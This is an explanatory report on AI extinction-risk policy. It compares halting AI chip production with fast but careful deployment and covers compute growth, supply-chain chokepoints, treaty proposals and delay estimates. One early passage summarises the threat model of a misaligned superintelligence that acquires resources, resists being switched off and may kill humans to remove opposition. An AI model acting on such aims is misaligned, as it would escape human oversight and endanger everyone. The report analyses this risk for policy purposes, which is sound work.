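# Halting AI Hardware or Deploying AI Quickly and Carefully: The Trade-offs for Extinction Risk

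## The two policies and the inputs to AI progress

A hardware halt and fast but careful deployment are two proposed policies for lowering the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. Under a hardware halt, governments would stop or sharply slow the production, improvement or installation of AI chips, the specialised processors on which large AI systems depend. Under fast but careful deployment, companies would build AI systems and release them quickly, while testing them, limiting risky uses and slowing down at the most dangerous stage. People on both sides take the danger seriously, but they disagree about whether extra time or extra experience does more to reduce it, and about how it changes during a delay.

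Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want more than a hardware halt. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closer to supporting quick, careful deployment. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, including the title word, which means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI of human-level ability across most tasks, and then to pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, Bostrom asks what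 is best for people already alive and counts deaths from disease and ageing as a harm of waiting, so his conclusion doesn't directly apply if the only concern is extinction.

Some positions fall between these two policies. For example, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 without trying to prevent it permanently, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

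### How AI could cause extinction

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting its internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up pursuing aims they never intended. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. A superintelligent system could therefore have a reason to remove people as well as the means to do it. This is the core of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, as Adler relays it in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the takeover scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book, the system finally carries out its plan openly, and it might begin by killing humans to remove opposition, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of that chapter. Adler stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is not describing today's systems, and that its argument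 does not apply if progress tapers off before superintelligence arrives. Weaker AI could also do great harm in human hands, for instance by spreading the ability to make new bioweapons or by helping to set off a major war, though it is less clear that either would kill everyone.

Safety research, the work that makes such outcomes less likely, includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it) and testing. Both policies depend on safety research, but their supporters disagree about when it progresses fastest.

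Bostrom's 2026 paper splits the timeline at the moment when AGI becomes technically possible. Before that moment, researchers can study only weaker precursors. After it, they can examine the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. He therefore puts the pause late, expecting a burst of rapid safety progress lasting weeks to months, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. Unrestricted acceleration is just as fast before AGI and differs only in having no commitment to pause once AGI is possible. Bostrom says that the value of safety tests depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to let the results change what they deploy. If they are not, fast but careful deployment is effectively the same as unrestricted acceleration.

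### Effective compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. Training creates or improves a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. The same chip can often do either job, which matters for any policy aimed at only one of them.

Three inputs determine how much a developer can do in training: the money it spends on compute, the compute each dollar buys, and the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithmic progress means any improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method halves the requirement, the developer is in the same position as if it had kept the old method and doubled its chips. Researchers therefore multiply the inputs into a single quantity:

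effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The research group Epoch AI publishes growth rates for the first two in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The cost of training frontier language models (the most capable ones at any time) rises about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance each year. The product of these rates is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. The match is a little lucky, since the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, but it shows how spending and chip performance per dollar combine to increase training compute.

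If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. If chip performance per dollar is frozen and everything else continues, effective compute still grows 10.5-fold a year (3.5 × 3), so stopping chip improvement alone would not stop AI progress. If spending is frozen too, effective compute grows threefold a year, from algorithms alone.

The threefold figure for algorithmic progress is the least certain part of this calculation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the same month, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. It also attributes much of the gain to better training data, which makes "algorithmic" a slightly misleading word.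 MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold, but this measures how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls. Catching up may be easier than leading, because followers can train on the output of stronger models. At tenfold a year, effective compute in the example above grows about 52-fold in a normal year, 35-fold without better chips, and tenfold even when hardware and spending both stand still.

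The inputs are also not independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran small-scale ablation experiments, which remove one innovation at a time to see how much worse the result gets, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. By their reading of the literature, innovations they did not test added less than another factor of ten. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that size. Epoch AI cautions that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the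 scale to which the study extends its results. If the pattern holds, though, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is a by-product of growing hardware, and a freeze on compute would slow it as well.

### What a policy can freeze

"Halting hardware" can mean at least four different things, and they act on different terms of the equation.

A government could freeze chip production by stopping factories from making AI chips or by limiting them to a quota. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan. This makes a production freeze more practical than it sounds. A freeze on chip improvement would instead let factories keep running, but only on existing designs. Recent sales of Google's AI chips show the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped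 about 65% more of these chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power shipped doubled. The average chip therefore became about a fifth more powerful in three months. A ban on better designs would have prevented that improvement, but not the increase in the number of chips shipped.

Data-centre construction is the third candidate. Chips can't run without buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A data centre drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so a freeze on new permits would have little effect at first unless it also covered sites already under construction. The largest known site has computing power equal to that of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects another to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

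The fourth option restricts how AI hardware is used but not the hardware itself, for example by capping the size of training runs while allowing inference to continue. Such a rule could take effect immediately, but it could also be lifted immediately because all the chips would still be in place.

A freeze on making new chips does not stop a leading developer from getting more existing ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI. A company with enough money could rent or buy some of that capacity, or move its own chips from serving customers to training, and so keep increasing the size of its training runs for a while after chip production stopped.

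### Stock and flow

The stock is all the AI chips in existence, and the flow is the new ones added each year. The usual unit for both is the H100-equivalent, which rates each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from early 2026, put the total sold to date at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and at recent growth rates that total should more than double by the end of the year. Not all of these chips are running, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is meant to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, and installation takes more time.

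As of October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, this pace began in 2024, after growth of about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Growth this fast means that most of the stock is new. If each year's sales are 2.5 times the last year's, the most recent year accounts for 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and the most recent two years for 84%. Fast growth also makes halting production very different from slowing it. If today's stock is 100, it reaches 250 in one year and 625 in two on the current trend. If factories only repeat last year's output, it reaches 160 and then 220. Under a complete production halt it stays at 100. This is an important limit on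 the policy, because only wear shrinks the stock, and chips last several years. Leading designs have typically dropped out of frontier training about four years after release, but that was because better chips replaced them, and under a halt there would be no replacements.

Raw arithmetic speed also understates what newer chips can do in inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power had grown 2.6 times. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, and an index based only on arithmetic doesn't include gains in either. A freeze on chip improvement might therefore limit the number of agents at work more than the size of the next training run.

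### State risk, step risk and takeoff

The benefit of a delay depends on the kind of risk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* popularised a distinction between state risk and step risk. A state risk accumulates the longer we stay in a situation. The standard example, which EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* also uses, is an asteroid strike. With no means of deflection, the chance of a hit by 2030 is higher than the chance of a hit by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, such as a new level of AI capability, and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. If the risk is purely a state risk with a constant hazard of 0.1%, waiting ten years carries a total risk of about 11%. If it is purely a step risk, waiting adds no risk by itself, and it helps only if people use the time to make the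 step safer.

AI is perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, but while people wait to take the step, they still face state risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Weaker AI systems may add to these risks.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Bostrom describes its speed as the effort going into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He expected the effort to rise during takeoff, as AI begins to contribute to its own development, and thought the resistance would probably fall. He therefore concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely and a slow one possible. This argument is among the most disputed in the book, and *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's summary of that chapter, finds it unconvincing.

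A compute overhang, meaning compute that exists but that nobody yet uses for the strongest AI, could make takeoff faster, because capability could jump when a limit is lifted or a better method turns up. Supporters of fast deployment now use the idea to argue against pauses, since chips can pile up during a ban on training. In 2014 Bostrom used it to argue against hardware progress. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the same group's notes on his chapter about hardware, he thought that more hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner, let developers build it by brute force with less understanding, and leave a larger overhang when it arrived, with less time to respond. More hardware would also give small and less careful projects a better chance. He judged faster hardware bad on balance if future generations count equally, but thought speed looked better if only people now alive count.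 His 2026 paper takes the standpoint of people now alive and leaves the other for later work.

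## How a halt on AI chips would work

Only a few companies can carry out each step in the AI chip supply chain, from blank silicon to a working data centre, and some steps have only one. Governments could intervene at any step, but their choice would determine how soon the halt took effect and which products it affected.

### The supply chain

Lithography machines print circuits onto discs of silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each one is the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a price of $200 million and notes that exporters already need permits from the Dutch government. It adds that the machines have remote kill switches,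 mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. If the Dutch government refused all permits, chipmakers could not expand, but the machines they already own would keep running unless the kill switches were used.

Fabrication plants, or fabs, use these machines to make the chips. TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips use a manufacturing process that probably only two or three fabs support, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Closing those fabs' AI chip lines is the most direct way to halt production. Some of the same fabs make phone chips, but inspectors could tell AI chips apart by their unusually large amounts of fast memory and their special circuits for multiplying matrices.

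That fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory, comes from three firms: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative of comparable scale or quality. Memory and packaging may be the best places for a narrow halt, since phones and laptops mostly use ordinary memory and simpler packaging.

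Chip design is harder to control than the other stages of chip production, because a design is information that engineers can copy or work on in secret. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Google and others design their own. But nobody can turn a design into chips without a factory, so governments could stop chips from improving by letting factories make only authorised designs.

The last step is the data centre. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, their heat and their power lines. A site hidden inside a mountain would still need power. By the book website's rough calculation, 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel generators would need about one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would need about 20 tankers.

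Advocates of a hardware halt think all this makes chips much easier to control than ideas or code. AI chips are expensive (an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025), and frontier training needs thousands of them. A country would probably need more than a decade to build its own supply chain. By contrast, anyone can copy a better algorithm for free. The same page estimates that only hundreds or a few thousand people now have the skills to improve frontier algorithms, though it notes that a conservative count could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. It predicts that laws against such research would slow progress without stopping everyone.

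China's chip industry is the main reason to doubt that the supply chain will stay so narrow. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that the Chinese firm SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of the United States tightening its export controls. SMIC did this without EUV machines. This is good evidence that controls aimed at one country encourage it to build its own factories, but weaker evidence against a joint halt, in which China would also have to close its production lines or open them to inspection. However, each new independent supplier adds another government whose cooperation a halt would need.

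### What each proposal would freeze

MIRI researchers wrote two of the four main proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines a Chip Production Moratorium, a worldwide stop to making new AI chips. A paper by Scher and colleagues, published later that year, contains the full text of a draft treaty. The other two proposals come from David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the non-profit Evitable. In April 2026 he proposed that governments dismantle the whole supply chain for advanced AI chips. He then co-authored a plan for a "hardwired pause", which *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) presents to a general audience. The table compares these proposals with a ban on building data centres.

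| Proposal | What it freezes | What it leaves running | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Production Moratorium | Production of new AI chips | Existing chips, for any purpose, unless governments add further rules | Rival states, each checking the other's fabs; one state alone as a last resort |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs, and research into better chips and algorithms | Tracked chip production, inference and small training runs | A coalition led by the United States and China, with inspectors |
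| Dismantling the supply chain | Production, and the existing stock as well | Ordinary computers and phones | Governments under an international commitment, with mutual checks |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier AI, and over time most or all of the old stock | Inference on approved models, using new chips | Governments willing to pause if others do |
| Data-centre moratorium | New buildings in one country or state | Chip factories, existing data centres and construction elsewhere | National, state or local authorities |

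The main attraction of the Chip Production Moratorium is that it is easy to check. Inspectors would only need to confirm that certain factories had stopped, not work out what any chip is computing, and rival states could do this independently. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to verifying that a factory has shut down or to watching for new ones. They are much less confident about chips that report their own location, which they say have no working prototypes.

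The moratorium's weakness is the existing stock of AI chips. Barnett and colleagues start from the possibility that nobody has yet built enough compute for dangerous AI, and they say the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon governments act. They wrote in July 2025, and at the growth rates Epoch AI reports, the stock has more than tripled since then. They consider controls on existing chips and on algorithm research helpful but possibly unnecessary, though such controls become harder to do without as the stock grows.

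MIRI's draft agreement would allow factories to keep making AI chips but would restrict research into better chips and better ways of making them. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Existing models could receive further training only up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

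To enforce these limits, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists, and a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to where it is installed, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China, as the first members of the governing council, could also choose to cap annual output to prevent stockpiling.

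Taiwan complicates a halt because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its diplomatic status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement that includes the United States.

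Scher and colleagues considered a complete ban on new chips but kept it as a fallback in case tracking fails, because a ban would give up the benefits of using those chips for safe purposes. They acknowledge that relying on tracking has a serious drawback, since a country that broke the agreement would already have the hardware. If governments had instead decommissioned the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

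In his dismantling plan, Krueger accepts the economic loss to get that decade. Governments would close the advanced fabs and get rid of the chips, buying out the companies and perhaps paying well above market price for unaccounted-for chips. He thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI itself, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. He also worries that the milder alternatives lead to mass surveillance, because dangerous AI gets cheaper to build every year and governments would have to watch more and more people to stop anyone from building it.

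The choice between keeping the chips and removing them depends mostly on whether inspectors can tell what a running chip is doing. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing inference. Controls built into the chips would be better, but Scher and colleagues think ones that could resist a capable government are two to five years away. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chip owners could evade the monitoring, and that even the suspicion of this could undermine trust between governments. The last resort would then be to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival governments confirm it, which would also end the benefits of inference.

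### The hardwired pause

The hardwired pause is meant to avoid this problem by making chips that are useless for training frontier models. The proposal comes from the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. Weinberg (2026) explains in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* that the group considers a world whose leaders would rather pause than continue, provided they can be confident that others are pausing too or that somebody would detect cheating reasonably soon. The group concludes that a pause of at least a decade is feasible in that world. Because the group assumes willing leaders, its conclusion addresses the objection that a pause is technically impossible, but not the objection that leaders will never want one.

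Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead. The new chips would run approved models quickly and cheaply but would be impractical for training a new frontier model. Over time they would replace most or all of the old stock. Theft and smuggling would then be less dangerous than under the draft agreement, where a stolen chip can still do anything it could before.

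In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues thought that inference-only hardware still needed significant work before real-world use. The company Taalas now makes an extreme version, chips that each run a single AI model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives their speed as about 17,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second for each user. This is around ten times as fast as the general-purpose chips that most AI runs on, so some customers might buy them even without a pause. But the model is permanently built into the chip, so if it turned out to have a serious flaw, the owner might have to replace the hardware.

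Governments would also need to decide which models to approve. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) favours a list of permitted models over a list of banned ones, because it is hard to rule out that a model could do prohibited research. The choice of models matters more now than when MIRI wrote its draft agreement. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models would obviously do much to advance superintelligence. *AI breakout time*, an essay on how to enforce a pause, argues that current models already speed up the development of their successors significantly by helping researchers fine-tune systems and improve training. Approved models might therefore keep helping people find better algorithms, even though nobody could use the new chips to train the next model.

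The old chips would remain a danger until governments replaced them. According to Krueger, the group's analysis indicates that governments could find and control over 99.9% of existing chips. That is a demanding standard, because it would let them miss at most about 15,000 of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in early 2026. After a year of growth, 0.1% of the stock would be at least 30,000.

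Smuggling alone could account for that many. According to *5G CATS* (2026), Nvidia chips worth a reported $1 billion reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business on charges of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators usually reconstructed such routes months or years later from shipping and payment records.

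Krueger's 99.9% estimate could still be right, because smuggled chips may be found later. If China joined the pause, its government could search its own territory, and large buyers would probably have put their chips in data centres that use a lot of power. Small clusters would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The estimate seems plausible if governments search seriously and sellers have kept good records, and too high otherwise.

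Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total, so the percentage may also be the wrong thing to measure. On their assumptions, 15,000 H100s in one place could do enough training to reach the draft agreement's ban in less than a day, while the same chips scattered in groups of 16 would take about two years. A halt that missed 1% of all chips, all in tiny clusters, could be safer than one that missed 0.1% in a single hidden data centre.

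### Slowing production instead of stopping it

A milder policy would let total compute grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. That is a factor of 10<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.58, so compute would double about every 18 months.

The current growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 0.4 orders of magnitude, so the target would halve the pace. Compute would take ten years to grow 100-fold instead of five. If today's stock is 100, it would reach 398 after three years, compared with about 1,560 on the current trend.

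In its first year, this policy would hold output close to its present level. Last year's sales make up about 60 of today's 100 units, and the target permits 58 more. Output could then grow again, to about 93 units in the second year and 147 in the third. Chipmakers would have to give up their planned expansion but would not have to close factories, so this version would probably face less resistance than a complete halt.

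Governments could enforce the target with production quotas. One possible control that Barnett and colleagues list is a limit on the number of chips a fab may make, and the draft agreement already allows yearly caps. However, a quota would need to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips. Otherwise, manufacturers could meet it by making each chip more powerful, as Google's recent chips show they can.

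### Data-centre moratoriums

Bans on building data centres have much more political support than bans on making chips. Krueger reports that in the November 2026 US midterm elections, 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres went against the industry. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after a campaign focused on an immediate moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium. Many supporters have reasons unrelated to extinction, such as higher electricity bills and large buildings near their homes.

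These bans have a practical advantage over the other proposals because a single government can impose one without a treaty. If enough places adopted them, expanding training would be harder. But Krueger, who wants a pause on AI itself, argues that a data-centre moratorium isn't enough and that governments need to target the chips.

A ban on building data centres does not stop anyone from making chips or installing them elsewhere. Unless the ban also covers exports, a company that can't build in Texas can build in another country. It can also replace the chips in an existing data centre with newer ones that do more work with the same electricity. Companies could stockpile chips they have nowhere to install and use them when the ban ends. A halt on chip production would prevent the upgrades and the stockpiling, although developers could still rent or move existing chips.

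A moratorium could also be too broad. Data centres host email, hospital records and online shops as well as AI, so the law would need to define which buildings it covers. A definition based on electricity use would affect some ordinary cloud services, while one based on AI chips would require some of the same inspections as a chip halt. Krueger and Sanders both favour measures beyond a halt on construction. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a separate bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

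### Economic costs

McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing more than $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure. That equals roughly 2% of US economic output, although some of it pays for equipment and construction abroad. A complete production halt would remove much of the reason for this spending, causing losses for chipmakers, memory firms, builders and power companies. It would also harm scientific computing.

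Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the US lead in AI. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse their new powers. Some supporters of a hardware moratorium expect it to cause trillions of dollars in losses and probably a recession, but they think the losses will be even larger if governments wait until more of the economy depends on AI.

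Compensating owners would add to the cost of any plan that removes existing chips. At $30,000 each, 15 million H100-equivalents would cost $450 billion, and the stock has grown since that count. The actual cost might be lower, because used chips lose value and newer designs give more computing power per dollar, but it would probably still be hundreds of billions. The US government might have to pay, because the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention such takings as one way to centralise chips.

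The plans differ considerably in cost. Krueger says that a hardwired pause would not ruin the US economy, which is somewhat plausible because factories would still have chips to make and data centres would still have customers to serve. It is harder to tell how much of today's investment depends on the expectation of better models. If investors are paying for future superintelligence rather than current chatbots, a pause on training could cause a crash even if every existing service kept running.

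The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding in which AI improved only as fast as computer chips did. The argument is that investment sustains its own momentum, which would be difficult to restart after a pause, and that the brief crisis at Nvidia over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 showed how easily investors take fright. For wolajacy, an AI winter would be a disaster, because never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction might welcome an AI winter, since it would make the pause last longer without further enforcement.

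### Combining a halt with deployment

Under the hardwired pause, a hardware halt is partly compatible with fast but careful deployment. Companies could continue to spread approved models through the economy, and faster inference chips might make those models cheaper to use. Researchers could study how the models behave with real users, and institutions could adapt to them. But they could not gain experience with much stronger systems, which Bostrom's argument for moving quickly relies on.

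A government could allow rapid development up to some level of capability and then switch the factories to inference-only chips. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce dangerous abilities, so a government that plans to stop just before that point could easily stop too late. If a model is already dangerous to run, governments have to control inference as well as training, which is harder and more intrusive. A list of approved models would help only if governments could keep the dangerous model off every older chip.

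A government that plans to let AI advance for a few more years and then pause would need to make similar preparations to one that wants to stop now. An inference-only chip takes time to design, and inspectors can't find old chips quickly if nobody has recorded where they went. Barnett and colleagues want governments to start tracking AI hardware and developing the controls well before they decide to use them.

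## How far a hardware halt slows AI

AI keeps improving during a halt on chip production because existing chips can still be used. The data centres that trained this year's models can train next year's with better methods, and researchers can use the same machines to look for those methods. How long the halt delays AI depends mostly on how fast methods improve without new hardware, which is one of the most uncertain numbers in the debate.

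### A worked example

Suppose dangerous AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches that level in about 2.8 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 12). The table compares this with a complete halt and with a milder policy that lets compute grow 1.58-fold a year.

| Policy | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Years to reach 1,000-fold |
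|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 4× | 3× | 2.8 |
| Slower chip production | 1.58× | 3× | 4.4 |
| Halt, research unaffected | none | 3× | 6.3 |
| Halt, research slows too | none | 1.5× | 17.0 |

The halt delays AI by 3.5 years if algorithms keep improving at the old pace, and by about 14 years if the loss of new hardware also cuts algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold. Most of the possible delay therefore comes indirectly, through slower research. The milder policy delays AI by 1.6 years without closing any factories, nearly half the 3.5 years from a complete halt.

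Faster algorithmic progress shrinks all these gains. *The Closing Window* collects estimates of that progress ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. At tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess, the 1,000-fold increase takes 1.9 years without a halt and 3.0 years with one, a delay of just over a year. At 60-fold, the delay is five months. The 60-fold estimate comes from the research on catching up with existing models, so it is probably too high for reaching new capabilities.

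The 1,000-fold requirement is also a guess, since nobody knows how much more effective compute dangerous AI would need. If the true figure is 30-fold, every number in the last column roughly halves.

The example also ignores chips that developers can move to training from other work. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that leading developers could move enough chips to increase training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years, while their total compute grew about 2.2-fold a year. The shift alone would then multiply training compute by two to five, which would take 9 to 18 months off the 6.3 years. Developers have probably moved some of these chips since then, and chips moved to training are no longer available for experiments.

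### How much algorithmic progress depends on compute

Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), a MIRI researcher who also co-wrote the moratorium proposal, tried to measure how many. Barnett listed 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. All concerned pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each improvement, Barnett used the original publication to calculate the total arithmetic in its experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

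Limiting researchers either to the compute that trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, or to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 improvements. The inventors of the transformer, for example, did their experiments on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no arithmetic, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing them could still take a lot of hardware. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

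The true requirements may be higher, because the publications leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method holds up in large models. They also contain little about research inside closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers who faced a cap would economise, for instance by stopping unpromising experiments sooner.

Barnett's caps apply to each researcher or company, so they are far stricter than a production halt, which would leave the largest companies with hundreds of thousands of chips. All 36 improvements would have been possible under such a halt. The hardware used for a typical innovation has been growing about 2.1-fold a year, and on that trend it would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A company with a fixed stock of a million H100s would then have nine more years before a typical innovation needed all of them, but it would have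 to run fewer experiments at once well before that.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models would keep improving if compute stayed at its current level. The researchers trained small models of two sizes, adding and removing known techniques. Some techniques helped at both sizes and together made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Others made the smaller model worse and neither helped nor hurt the larger one, which fits the idea that they help at larger scales. The paper concludes that hardware limits would slow progress but could not prevent all of it. That seems right, but a 3.5-fold gain is only a little more than one year's progress at a rate of threefold per year, and because the experiment tested existing methods, it doesn't show how quickly anyone would find the next such gain.

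Barnett also counts every innovation equally, though a few have mattered far more than others. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude, to two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the move to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. At the small scale of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, they estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold. That is 1.35-fold a year, even slower than the last row of the table assumes.

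A halt today could still allow more than 1.35-fold progress, because it would hold compute at today's enormous scale. A new invention as good as the transformer would deliver its full benefit at that scale straight away. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for the compute levels of 2017, so a freeze that year would still have allowed a very large jump, though the advantage would then have stopped growing. They add that limits on compute could also keep researchers from noticing good ideas, because a method that works well only at scale looks unimpressive in a small test.

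Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the dependence into an equation. They measure ability by time horizon, a metric from the research group METR: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Their model makes the horizon depend on effective compute and has algorithms improve at the rate

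dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly. When E grows steadily, log A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as log E, and this ratio is about 0.95 for OpenAI. Both parts of effective compute then depend on hardware, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Adding human researchers to the equation makes the drop about 45% instead of 50%.

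The paper tested the theory on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families that each include models of different sizes built with the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, though the paper describes this evidence as limited. It then applied the theory to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for an 80% success rate is seven years.

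In the same equation, a complete freeze means E stays fixed. Progress continues, but each gain makes the next one slower. If algorithms start out improving threefold a year, the 1,000-fold gain in the worked example takes 21 years when β is 0.3 and 56 years when β is 0.5 (both values are illustrative). A constant 1.5-fold rate is therefore a simplification and could be too fast for the later years of a long halt.

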